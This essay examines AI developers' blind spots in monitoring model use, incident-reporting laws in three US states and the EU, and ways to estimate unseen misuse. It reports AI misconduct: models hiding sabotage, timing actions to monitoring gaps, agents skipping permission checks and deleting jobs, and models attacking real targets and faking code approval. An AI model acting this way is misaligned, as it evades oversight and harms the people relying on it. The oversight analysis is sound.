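The longest argument in the August report concerns misalignment, which means roughly that a model acts on motives its developer would object to. Anthropic lists eight ways this could lead to catastrophe, most of them inside an AI company. For example, a model might secretly do poor work on safety research, or hide dangerous code for future models to use. In the two that take place elsewhere, a model might undermine research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government.

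Anthropic has little direct evidence about what happens in those places. In section 2.4 of the February report, it describes how its own staff use Opus 4.6, but concedes about other organisations that "We know less about the precise nature of its use". It expects major governments, technology companies and some other AI developers to use the model heavily. Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department showed that the company cannot directly see how the department uses Claude Gov. Section 2.8.1.2 of the February report covers that model under alignment assessments, which are tests of how a model behaves.

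In August Anthropic explained more explicitly how it expects to catch a misaligned model. It argues that a model would have to try many times before it caused a catastrophe, that many of the attempts would occur where Anthropic monitors, that the monitors would notice at least one, and that staff would then stop the model. Repeated attempts do make detection more likely. If the monitors had only a 2 percent chance of noticing each attempt, they would have about an 87 percent chance of noticing at least one of 100 attempts.

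That argument covers Anthropic's internal use. Anthropic gives a shorter argument about use outside the company, which it expects to be lower in volume and more conservative, and therefore less risky. It presumably means work in which a model acts with little supervision, and it may well be right that a government department gives an agent less freedom than an AI laboratory does. But a developer that can't see into a classified network can't confirm this, and customers may give their agents more freedom as the agents improve.

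### How much Anthropic sees of its own use

Anthropic publishes unusually specific figures about its internal monitoring. It reviews some of its staff's use of Claude with automated monitors after the fact. rud.is lists the shares:

- All completions with extended reasoning from the most common software for running agents.
- 25 percent of potentially impactful actions by the most common coding agents.
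- 0.2 percent of other internal API traffic that shows signs of tool use.
- 0.02 percent of everything else, inconsistently.

According to rud.is, the cyber incidents behind the higher misalignment rating all occurred in the traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2 percent. That traffic presumably came from Anthropic's own hacking tests, where such a small sample was unlikely to include the six runs that affected real organisations.

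A second automated stage then removes false alarms, and staff read about 50 cases a week. thezvi reports that the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two of the cases Anthropic measured it also discards most of the real problems. These figures are close to a published detection probability, and they apply to the use that Anthropic can watch best. Anthropic adds that an AI that understands its situation well could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage. A misaligned model that did so could make all its attempts where nobody looks, so repeating them would not increase the chance of detection.

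Section 5.2.5 describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster (a group of linked computers) with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of them deleted many computing jobs, which is how staff found out. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this because there is no record. It has since added controls that would very probably have blocked the agents from skipping permissions, though its monitors still don't cover every employee.

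Anthropic has promised to fix this inside the company. One of its safety goals, which does not extend to customers, is an "eyes on everything" state in which it would keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them.

### A higher rating for evidence not yet seen

In late July the UK's AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with the normal safeguards removed and internet access switched on. In ten runs a model acted against real targets on the internet without being told to. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to fake approval for the change.

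Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts, which AISI held, when it published its August report. It raised the misalignment rating from very low to low anyway, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) focused on this change. Anthropic said its own arguments "likely still support" the old rating, but that the recent incidents had made it less certain.

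Anthropic knew that something had gone wrong but not the details, and it reasonably assumed that they could be bad. It knew to be cautious because AISI had told it that the transcripts existed. Developers get no similar notice about conversations on private laptops. The February report might have needed the same caution about the human feedback platforms, but Anthropic didn't know of any reason for it.

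### Evidence from outside the logs

Some of Anthropic's arguments, such as the one about prompt injection in section 4.5.5.4, depend very little on seeing conversations. In prompt injection, text planted on a web page or in a file takes control of an agent that reads it. Some customers' agents are exempt from the biological classifiers, so an attacker might hijack one and use it to work on a weapon. Anthropic considers this extremely unlikely to give an attacker meaningful help. It argues that if hijacking agents worked reliably, criminals would already be doing it on a large scale to get free use of the models for ordinary work, and as far as anyone knows no large operation of this kind has succeeded.

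This inference rests on an absence of incidents, but it is stronger than most inferences of that kind. A large operation would run up other people's bills, and the developer keeps billing records even under zero data retention (ZDR), so the chance of detecting large-scale theft should be fairly high. The chance is lower for an attacker who needs only one agent for a few days, and that attacker might also accept a method too unreliable to make money.

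According to thezvi, Anthropic estimates the risk from new kinds of weapon using three probabilities: a 1 to 10 percent chance that a given group attempts such a weapon, a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that a finished weapon is used. Multiplying these gives a risk between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single group. For ten groups the range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the one thezvi quotes from the report. None of the three figures comes from records of how people use Claude, so better monitoring would not change them unless it caught someone attempting such a weapon. thezvi considers the figures too low, especially the chance of accidental release.

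Anthropic interviewed people in other fields to judge whether AI is speeding up their research. One interviewee estimated that AI had made robotics research about 10 percent faster. One person's estimate is weak evidence, but interviews can reach laboratories whose conversations Anthropic can't read. They work much better for studying legitimate research than misuse, because researchers will happily describe a useful tool.

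### How other developers treat unseen use

Other developers' published arguments deal with unseen use in different ways. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an argument that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, so if the tests are right, it doesn't matter who uses the model or where. Unseen use is a bigger problem for the company's framework for judging safeguards, which lets a low count of past misuse justify weaker safeguards.

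Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested a version it had deliberately made more dangerous, which doesn't require knowing how people later use the models. Z.AI and Concordia AI's framework instead relies on an argument about how much risk a release adds and on monitoring by hosts.

| Document | Unseen use | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February report, section 4 | Customers' conversations that Anthropic does not store | Relies mainly on real-time classifiers |
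| The same section | Contractors on the human feedback platforms | Left out by mistake |
| Anthropic's August report, section 2 | Work inside other companies and governments | Expects lower volume and more caution |
| The same section | Transcripts held by AISI | Raises the rating |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case | Use after release | Argues from tests that the model lacks the ability |
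| OpenAI's gpt-oss tests | Modified copies | Tests a version made worse on purpose |
| Z.AI and Concordia AI's framework | Downloaded copies | Compares the model with existing tools and relies on hosts |

Testing for the worst case is the most cautious of these approaches, but it also has the greatest downside if it leads a developer to withhold a useful model. Assuming that outside use is mild is the least reliable, because the developer can't check that assumption without seeing the use.

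Anthropic's reports may look worse than other companies' because they contain more admissions. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion, published later that month, is similarly frank about missed warnings, but it covers one incident. Neither thezvi nor rud.is takes the admissions as a sign of unusual carelessness at Anthropic. thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad and was surprised that Anthropic disclosed them.

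General measures of openness provide limited information about use that developers cannot see. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford University, assesses what developers disclose about how they build their models and what happens after release. It publishes companies' answers, including those in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Its questions cover, for instance, where training data comes from and whether a developer collects any of it through its own products. The index can show that one company publishes more about its users than another, but even a very detailed account may cover only the customers whose conversations the developer holds.

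To show that difference, an index would have to record what share of a model's use each published figure covers. Anthropic partly discloses this for child abuse reports by stating that its detection runs on its first-party services. A percentage would be more useful, and Anthropic could probably estimate one from billing records and its cloud partners' sales.

### Who checks the reports

Outside review could catch a group of users that a developer has forgotten, but reviews of Anthropic's reports have so far been narrow. METR, the research organisation that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed only section 3 of the February report, on automated research. METR received some non-public material from Anthropic, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk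 was very low.

METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic intended to make, so the review did have an effect. But the contractor problem fell under section 4, on weapons, which METR was not reviewing. A METR staff member also spent three weeks in February and March looking for ways around Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. As far as the published accounts show, this work did not cover the human feedback platforms either.

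For its earlier pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic (2025) gave METR and an internal team all the text that it removed from the public version. But the report concentrated on evidence up to 20 August 2025 and left out most of what Anthropic had learned after deployment. The reviewers therefore had little field evidence to judge alongside the reasoning and tests.

Anthropic rarely has to seek a review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy requires one only if the company has removed a significant amount from the public report and the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), since version 3.2 took effect on 29 April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, can request a review and must approve the reviewers. The Trust did not request one for the August report, and thezvi thinks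 it should at least do so next time.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft August report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model's review, which took 24 minutes, noted its conflict of interest and described the misalignment section as candid and largely faithful, but called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed an entire incident from the public version when it could have described the incident abstractly. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report without fully addressing them.

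This kind of check can compare a report with the company's own records much faster than a person could, and the published criticisms suggest it was more than a formality. It does not help with conversations that Amazon holds or a classified network. It might have caught the contractor gap in February, because the flag that switched off the classifiers was in Anthropic's code, but only if someone had asked the model which users the classifiers did not cover.

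## Who must report an incident that the developer never sees?

Developers choose how much their risk reports disclose about use they cannot see, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to a government office. In all four places, the duty begins only when the developer knows of or suspects an incident. Incidents the developer never hears about usually go unreported, because hardly anyone else has a duty to report them.

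### What starts the clock

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) is already in force. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect the same day, but many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law's core requirements as substantially the same as those of the other two states.

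The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how they can do this. Providers may comply in other ways, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but METR's *Frontier AI regulations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the Code's signatories. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

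| | California | New York | EU (Code of Practice) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Whoever trained the model, if training took more than 10^26 calculations | Same | Signatories that provide a model with systemic risk | Same as California |
| What counts | A "critical safety incident" | Same definition | A serious incident that the model led to, directly or indirectly | Substantially the same as California |
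| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | Learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| If there is an imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline | 24 hours |
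| Duty to look | Only what a large developer's own safety framework promises | Same | "Appropriate" monitoring, and a review of police and media reports | A large developer's own framework, plus a yearly outside audit |

Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call New York's 72-hour reporting deadline a marked departure from California's 15 days. For incidents that are hard to see, when the clock starts matters more than the length of the deadline. If it starts when the developer notices the incident, a developer that takes three months to notice and two days to report has met a 72-hour deadline.

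California's trigger is the narrowest, since a company that only suspects an incident can argue that it has not yet discovered one. New York and Illinois close this gap with "reasonable belief" wording, which McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes in the Illinois bill. Under the Code, a signatory must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. But none of these triggers depends on what the developer would have known if it had kept logs.

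According to the National Law Review, an earlier version of New York's law defined a safety incident as a "known incidence" of critical harm. The final version drops the word "known", so a disaster that nobody has linked to a model can still be a critical safety incident, although nobody has to report it.

### What counts as an incident

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of the following:

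- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about. This means that a model materially contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.
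- The developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

Because of the condition about human oversight, a criminal who uses a model to plan an attack on a hospital network and directs each step himself does not cause a critical safety incident, however much damage he does. Yet zero data retention (ZDR) makes this kind of misuse, spread over many requests, the hardest to detect. The state laws also don't cover the fraud against the pensioner, or the Tumbler Ridge shooting, since eight people died and nobody had lost control of a model.

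The Code covers much more than the state laws do. The reporting deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Even a single death must be reported if the model's involvement led to it. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would fall under the five-day rule. The state laws would cover it only under their clause on deceiving the developer, and only if the agents' behaviour met all the conditions of that clause.

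### When only the customer has the records

Suppose a company that maintains hospital equipment uses a hosted model as an agent under ZDR. The agent ignores its instructions, gets into a hospital's network and switches off patient monitors, and two patients die. The company's logs record what the agent did, but the developer kept no text and its filters flagged nothing. In the three states, this would probably qualify as a loss of control that causes death, and in the EU as a death.

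In California, the customer has no duty to report, because it did not train the model. The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, so until somebody tells the developer, no one is required to report. The customer may use the state's public reporting channel, but its lawyers could well advise against it.

New York puts the duty on the same company but sets a lower threshold. If a newspaper names the model and quotes the hospital's engineers, the developer may already have enough for a reasonable belief, and the 72 hours would begin before it had confirmed anything. If the monitoring software in the customer's storage had also sent the developer a high-severity alert that night, the alert alone would probably not be enough, since it would not mention any deaths, but the alert and the newspaper story together might be. New York's text does not settle whether a company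 has "learned" information that exists only on its computers, such as an alert that no employee has opened.

Once the reporting duty applies in Illinois, the result should be the same as in New York. Reports would go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Davis Wright Tremaine lists incident reporting among the duties of large developers from January 2028.

The Code requires more of the developer. It must review police reports, news stories, social media and incident databases, and tell customers and others how to report incidents to it, so it could not ignore the news about the hospital. Once it becomes aware that its model was involved, it has ten days to file a first report, or five if the intrusion counts as a serious breach. That report could be short, because the Code asks for details "to the best of their knowledge" and lets a company record what it does not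 yet know. A full report also needs an analysis of the causes, including the inputs that led the model to act as it did. The customer has those inputs, and the Code cannot require a customer that has not signed it to share them.

If the customer is the provider of a product that counts as a high-risk AI system, it might have a separate duty to report under Article 73 of the AI Act. Laws on medical equipment may also require a report of the deaths, though not necessarily of the model's part in them. OpenAI makes its ZDR customers responsible for any reporting the law requires, but the three state laws require no incident reports from an ordinary customer.

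### When the model is a modified download

Now suppose the company ran the agent on its own servers, using an open-weight model that an unknown person had downloaded, trained not to refuse requests, and uploaded under a new name.

The company still has no duty to report under the state laws, and the unknown modifier probably has none either. California and New York require that a frontier developer "has used, or intends to use" computing power above the threshold, and someone who spent a few hundred dollars on retraining has not. But both states add up the computing power for the original training and for later modifications when they decide whether something is a frontier model. Retraining such a model could therefore count as training a frontier model, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* summarises Illinois' definition of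 a frontier developer as covering anyone who does that. Even if a court found that the modifier had a duty, nobody would know whom to ask for the report.

The original developer is the best candidate. It must report incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models, and the laws define deployment to include making a model available for modification and copying, so publishing the weights clearly counts as deployment. A developer could argue that a retrained copy is no longer its model, but this question would rarely come up. The developer would first have to learn that the agent in the hospital's network was built from its weights, and neither the company nor the modifier has to tell it.

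Many open-weight models may be outside these laws. California only encourages a developer to report if the original model was trained with less computing power than the threshold. The laws apply to developers abroad as long as people in the state can use the model, though collecting a penalty from them might be difficult.

The Code's glossary treats versions of a model with few or no safeguards as part of the same model for assessing risk. Signatories are also expected to help "downstream modifiers" report incidents to them. The glossary does not specify whether a stranger's version counts, but a signatory that learned its weights were involved in an incident would find it hard to justify not reporting it. An anonymous modifier is unlikely to use the reporting channel, however. So in the EU the duty to report falls on the original developer, but in practice no one has that duty unless the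 developer learns of the incident.

### What the Code requires developers to look for

Of the four regimes, only the Code contains a general duty to monitor a model after release. It lists 11 example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, and watching software repositories, known malware and public forums for patterns of use. Signatories must take these methods into account but may choose among them.

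The Code has a firmer requirement for signatories that provide an AI system containing their own model. Their monitoring must include the model's behaviour in that system. This covers OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, but not applications that customers build through the API, so the Code is strictest about the use that developers already see best.

The list of examples also includes "privacy-preserving logging" of inputs and outputs. The Code sets no minimum period for keeping conversations, so offering zero data retention (ZDR) does not by itself breach it. A signatory must keep the information it gathers about serious incidents for five years, but this does not help if it gathered none.

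The Code does not generally exempt openly released models from monitoring. It suggests monitoring hidden reasoning only for models whose weights are not public, but its other methods apply to both kinds of model. For a downloaded copy, the realistic methods are searching repositories, malware and forums, and perhaps checking for watermarks. Ukraine's CERT-UA linked LameHug to an open-weight model by examining the malware.

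Under the Code, monitoring also lasts only until the developer retires the model from the market. A hosted model stops working for everyone at about that point, but copies of an open-weight model stay in use. A developer could take its old weights off its website and argue that its duty to monitor them had ended.

The drafters recognized in a recital that information about what led to an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company becomes aware of it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reads this as the reason providers need to track information before anything goes wrong. The Code also requires signatories to explain to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use a model. The AI Office could use that requirement to ask why a developer expects unseen use to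 be mild.

### Do these laws reward not looking?

A developer that keeps logs for 30 days and finds an incident must report it within 72 hours or risk a penalty, but a developer that keeps no logs and never hears of an incident that caused the same harm has no duty to report it. The second developer can also state publicly that it knows of no incidents, since the state laws do not penalise good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

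The frameworks that large developers must publish protect only partly against this. They must describe how the company identifies critical safety incidents, and the company can be fined for not following its own framework. A company that promises little monitoring therefore has little to comply with. The laws also require large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months, but require nothing similar for customers' use.

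The fine for failing to report an incident gives developers only a weak reason to avoid learning of one. It is at most $1 million per violation in California, and at most $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York. It applies only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The scrutiny and lawsuits that might follow a report are a stronger reason, but the states exempt incident reports from public records requests, and under the Code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

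Developers also have their own reasons to look for incidents. Anthropic imposed its 30-day retention rule in June 2026 against its commercial interests, and none of these laws required it. Zero data retention (ZDR) exists mainly because customers wanted it. There is no good evidence so far that a reporting law has led any developer to keep fewer records. The incentive to do so would matter more if the states lowered their thresholds to cover ordinary fraud or hacking, because a developer that kept logs would then have many more incidents to report.

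Critics of a duty to monitor can argue that it would force developers to store and read legally protected material. A hospital may not be free to let an AI company keep patient records, and a law firm has similar duties to its clients. The Code allows for this by preserving confidentiality obligations to the extent that EU law requires and letting companies redact their incident reports accordingly. California's SB 53 goes further for government work, because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Secrecy terms for a model on a classified network could therefore override the duty to report.

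This is a good objection to a rule that developers must keep every conversation, but it is much weaker against lighter duties. A developer could test its filters on every route, count alerts, and follow up news reports that mention its models without storing anyone's text. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing also keep conversations away from the developer's staff.

The objection is weakest against a duty on the customer. In the hospital case, the maintenance company already holds the records lawfully, and it could report that an agent broke into a network without handing over any patient's data. European data protection law similarly requires a company that processes data for another to tell it about a breach. Extending this rule to AI would have drawbacks, because thousands of businesses would have to recognise a reportable incident, and any that had misused the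 model would have a strong reason not to report it. But the three state laws currently place no duty on the customer, the one party that knows what happened, and changing that would probably reveal more than giving developers a shorter deadline.

### Official counts

None of the three states had to produce a count of incidents by the end of 2026. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce its first report from 1 January 2027, and the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services from 1 January 2028. Illinois' first report is due on 1 January 2029, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. Signatories to the Code commit to reporting incidents to the AI Office, but the Code does not provide for a public total.

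In California and New York, the reports will describe incidents only in anonymised, aggregated form, and New York's must also include any recommended changes to the law. The reports will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed. Each office must review what developers send but may choose whether to review reports from the public, so a warning from a customer or victim might be left out. California's attorney general will separately summarise reports from employees whose work concerns the risk of such incidents. That summary could reveal cases that a company knew about and did not report.

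A first count of zero would be unsurprising because the thresholds are so high. It would also be weak evidence about harms that nobody had traced to a model. By the rule of three, a year with no reports is compatible with an underlying rate of up to three qualifying incidents a year if developers learn of and report every one, and up to 30 if they do so for only one in ten.

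## What other evidence can stand in for the missing record?

Developers will learn little from reporting laws about use they cannot see, so they need other evidence. They can measure how often they catch a known incident, summarise conversations without reading them, collect reports from outsiders, ask customers to audit themselves, and pool findings with other companies and governments. Most of these methods work best on services where the developer already holds the logs. Reports from outsiders are the main exception, but they are the hardest to use for estimating how often a problem occurs.

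### Staging incidents with a known answer

Planted attacks can test the monitoring software in a customer's storage and measure what share of incidents a developer notices on its own service. A team carries out, say, 200 acts of simulated misuse without warning the reviewers. Suppose the filters flag 120 of them, reviewers recognise 90 of those as misuse, and all 90 reach the people who maintain the safety argument. The detection probability is 45 percent, give or take about 7 points for chance. The developer can use that figure instead of a guess to estimate how many incidents could have occurred without any being recorded.

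GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies publish the share of model output they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. Separate figures show where cases get lost. In the example, the filters lose 80 cases and the reviewers lose 30, so the filters need attention first. The recommendation covers companies' internal agents, and GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about such monitoring.

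A developer also has to decide what counts as catching an incident. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested automated monitors on synthetic records of agents at work, including harmful projects divided into small steps. Monitors that judged the agent's actions could tell harmful records from harmless ones. But on the divided projects, their first flag fell within the harmful part of the record in 33 to 50 percent of harmful cases. In the others it came too early, too late or not at all. An early flag may be luck, and a late one may not prevent anything, so a count of flagged records would overstate the monitors' performance. The monitors also flagged cases in which the model had refused, which would inflate a count of successful misuse.

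Staging incidents is harder when someone else runs the model. With Amazon's permission, a developer could open an ordinary Bedrock account, misuse its own model and see whether anyone reports the misuse back. Amazon's documentation doesn't describe a channel for such reports. If the model runs on a customer's isolated network, only the customer could run this test.

No one centrally monitors downloaded models, but researchers can test whether outsiders notice misuse. PromptLock was an accidental test in which analysts identified the model it used but not its authors. Researchers could deliberately upload 50 similar samples and count how many of them analysts trace to a model, though security companies might reasonably object to spending their time on fakes.

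### Comparing two lists

Testers can only stage attacks they have thought of, but the overlap between two independent lists of real incidents can be used to estimate how many incidents both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose a developer's filters find 40 frauds in a year, and banks separately trace 30 frauds to the same model. Twelve frauds are on both lists.

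1. The developer found 12 of the banks' 30 cases, which is 40 percent.
2. If the banks' cases are typical, the developer finds about 40 percent of all cases.
3. Its 40 cases are therefore 40 percent of the total, which makes about 100 in all.
4. The two lists contain 58 different cases (40 + 30 − 12), so both missed about 42.

Multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by their overlap gives a quick estimate of the total, 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The lists are short, so the estimate is rough, with a 95 percent range of about 65 to 130.

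The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes a case neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This assumption often fails because some cases are easy for everyone to notice. Suppose there are 100 clumsy frauds and 900 careful ones that neither the developer nor the banks could catch. The lists would still contain 40 and 30 cases and share 12, and the estimate would still be 100, although the true number is 1,000.

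OpenAI has reported that its monitor for internal agents flags every transcript that employees independently flagged. The two-list calculation would then give an estimate of zero missed cases. GovAI objects that the result is weak evidence if employees catch only the obvious cases.

Other errors make the estimate too high. If the developer closes an account as soon as a filter flags it, the fraudster may never reach a victim, and a case that would have been on both lists will be missing from the banks' list. Failing to match cases also raises the estimate. The bank holds the message, the developer holds the request, and someone has to recognise that they belong to the same fraud. If people recognised only 6 of the 12 shared cases, the estimate would double to 200. A developer that receives only an alert's category and severity often cannot match it to a request.

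A developer can still treat the estimate of 100 as a minimum if it has good reason to think that its matching is reliable and that the overlap consists mainly of easy cases. Security companies could also compare the malware they have found that calls an open-weight model, but this would only estimate the number of programs that contain the model's name.

No developer seems to have published such an estimate for misuse of its models. Some cases appear on two companies' lists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used Claude throughout its operations. The group took control of hotel WiFi systems to send malware to guests, a method Microsoft had described in a July report. But one shared case is far too few for an estimate, and companies that exchange intelligence don't have independent lists. To make one, they should record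 which cases each of them found before hearing from the other.

### Summaries that hide the conversations

Anthropic's Clio, which finds patterns of use without staff having to read the conversations, works in four steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description that omits private details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions.
3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary.
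4. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still reveals something private.

Anthropic estimated that running Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. For safety work, it uses a version that leaves out step 4. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a small number of authorised staff can link that version's results back to individual accounts.

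The safety version has found misuse that a filter checking one conversation at a time would miss. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them.

Anthropic also tested Clio on synthetic conversations with known topics. The tool sorted 94 percent of the ordinary conversations correctly and 84 percent of the concerning ones. But *Clio* warns that the tool cannot prove that a pattern is absent, and its results are much better evidence about common misuse than about rare, catastrophic misuse.

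Anthropic has also used Clio to check other filters. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and Anthropic compared the ratings with its classifiers' flags. The classifiers had flagged only 31 percent of the conversations in a group about unrestrained fictional role-play. This resembles comparing two lists, but both lists came from one company's automated systems reading the same text, so the systems may well miss the same things.

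Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. In 2026 the company let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR each design a study of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes these as probably the first independent public studies of an AI company's own usage data. But the studies included no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

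The same appendix warns researchers about questions that force an answer. A model told to name a problem in every conversation will name one even where none exists, so the results will overstate how often things go wrong. The researchers can't read the conversations to check. A developer that used such summaries as evidence in a safety argument couldn't check them either, unless authorised staff read a sample of the conversations.

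The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work, covers more business use. Since September 2025 it has included traffic from Anthropic's own API, which Anthropic describes as mostly business use. The June 2026 edition drew on continuous samples of chats, coding sessions and API requests (Anthropic, 2026). PPC Land, a trade publication, notes that the API covered by the index is separate from Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. The index probably also leaves out customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, since Clio excluded them even from its safety runs in 2024.

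These exclusions result more from contracts than from technology. A developer could write the short description while processing a ZDR request and keep only a running count of topics. Amazon could do the same on Bedrock. Customers would have to agree, and they have some reason to hesitate. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports extracting private details from a local copy of Clio and disputes that Anthropic's August 2026 privacy audit rules out the attack.

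*Urania* (2025) proposes a system that uses differential privacy, a formal guarantee that limits how much any one conversation can affect the published summary. This should reassure a hospital more than a promise that the software removes names. But the same limit prevents the summary from revealing a single serious case. Stronger privacy therefore makes the tool better for measuring ordinary use but worse for finding the event that matters most to a safety argument.

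### Reports from outsiders

Victims, security researchers and journalists can notice harm however a model is run, because they see its effects and don't need the logs. Anthropic takes reports through an email address for safety problems, a form for security flaws, and bug bounties. Some of its staff also watch public forums, and it pays an outside company to search public sources for abuse of its platform. Similar searches could find complaints about a model that ran on Amazon's servers or a private laptop, but the developer could rarely confirm them from its own records.

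Incident databases collect reports that have already become public. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found 296 incidents involving deepfakes (synthetic images, audio or video that imitate real people) in the AI Incident Database between March 2017 and September 2025, based on 1,114 media reports. That is about three a month worldwide, which can only be a tiny fraction of the deepfakes made. The database shows what kinds of harm reach the news, and new kinds may appear there before any developer reports them.

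The number of reports partly measures press attention. Incidents had nearly four reports each on average, and a famous victim will attract more coverage than a pensioner who loses her savings. Since 2021 the median delay in reporting has been one day, but harms that take months to notice, or that the press never covers, are less likely to be in the data.

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so researchers estimated deepfake use from stars on eight software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Stars work like bookmarks, and the researchers gave older ones less weight. This measure can track programmers' interest, but it probably misses people who make deepfakes with an app and have never visited GitHub. The researchers concluded that database figures alone are not enough and that interpreting them takes knowledge of the particular field.

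Comparing two public databases would not help much with the missing cases. The OECD's incident monitor also draws on news coverage, so the databases will tend to contain the same well-publicised events. It would be better to compare a public database with a bank's fraud records or a hotline's files, though these rarely identify the AI model involved.

### Customers who audit themselves

When a customer holds the only record, the developer can ask it to examine that record and report the results. An agreement might require the customer to list the places where it uses the model, stage a set number of incidents, read a sample of conversations, and report how many cases of misuse it confirmed and how they happened. The developer would never see the conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI already approve zero-data-retention customers one at a time, so they could make a yearly audit a condition of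 approval. Little public evidence exists so far about what such audits find.

Customers can be slow to notice misuse. In one case in Anthropic's September threat report, criminals stole a company's AI API key through its software suppliers and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An audit at the end of the year would have found this much too late to stop it, but the developer would at least have learned that it happened.

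A customer also has to know which models it runs, and employees often use AI tools that their employer hasn't approved. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested an open detection program on synthetic agents running on company computers. Monitoring network traffic could not find models that ran entirely on the machine. The program found these models by checking which software modules were loaded and which local ports (the channels programs use to communicate) were open. It raised no false alarms in nine harmless sessions, although the researchers say one of these was no longer a fair test. The remaining eight sessions are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 30 percent.

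This gives large employers a way to find open-weight models on their own machines, which the models' developers can't do. It doesn't help find a model that a fraudster runs on his own laptop. An outside auditor might catch a dishonest company that left out its worst cases, but would need access to the same sensitive text that the customer wanted to protect.

### Sharing among developers and governments

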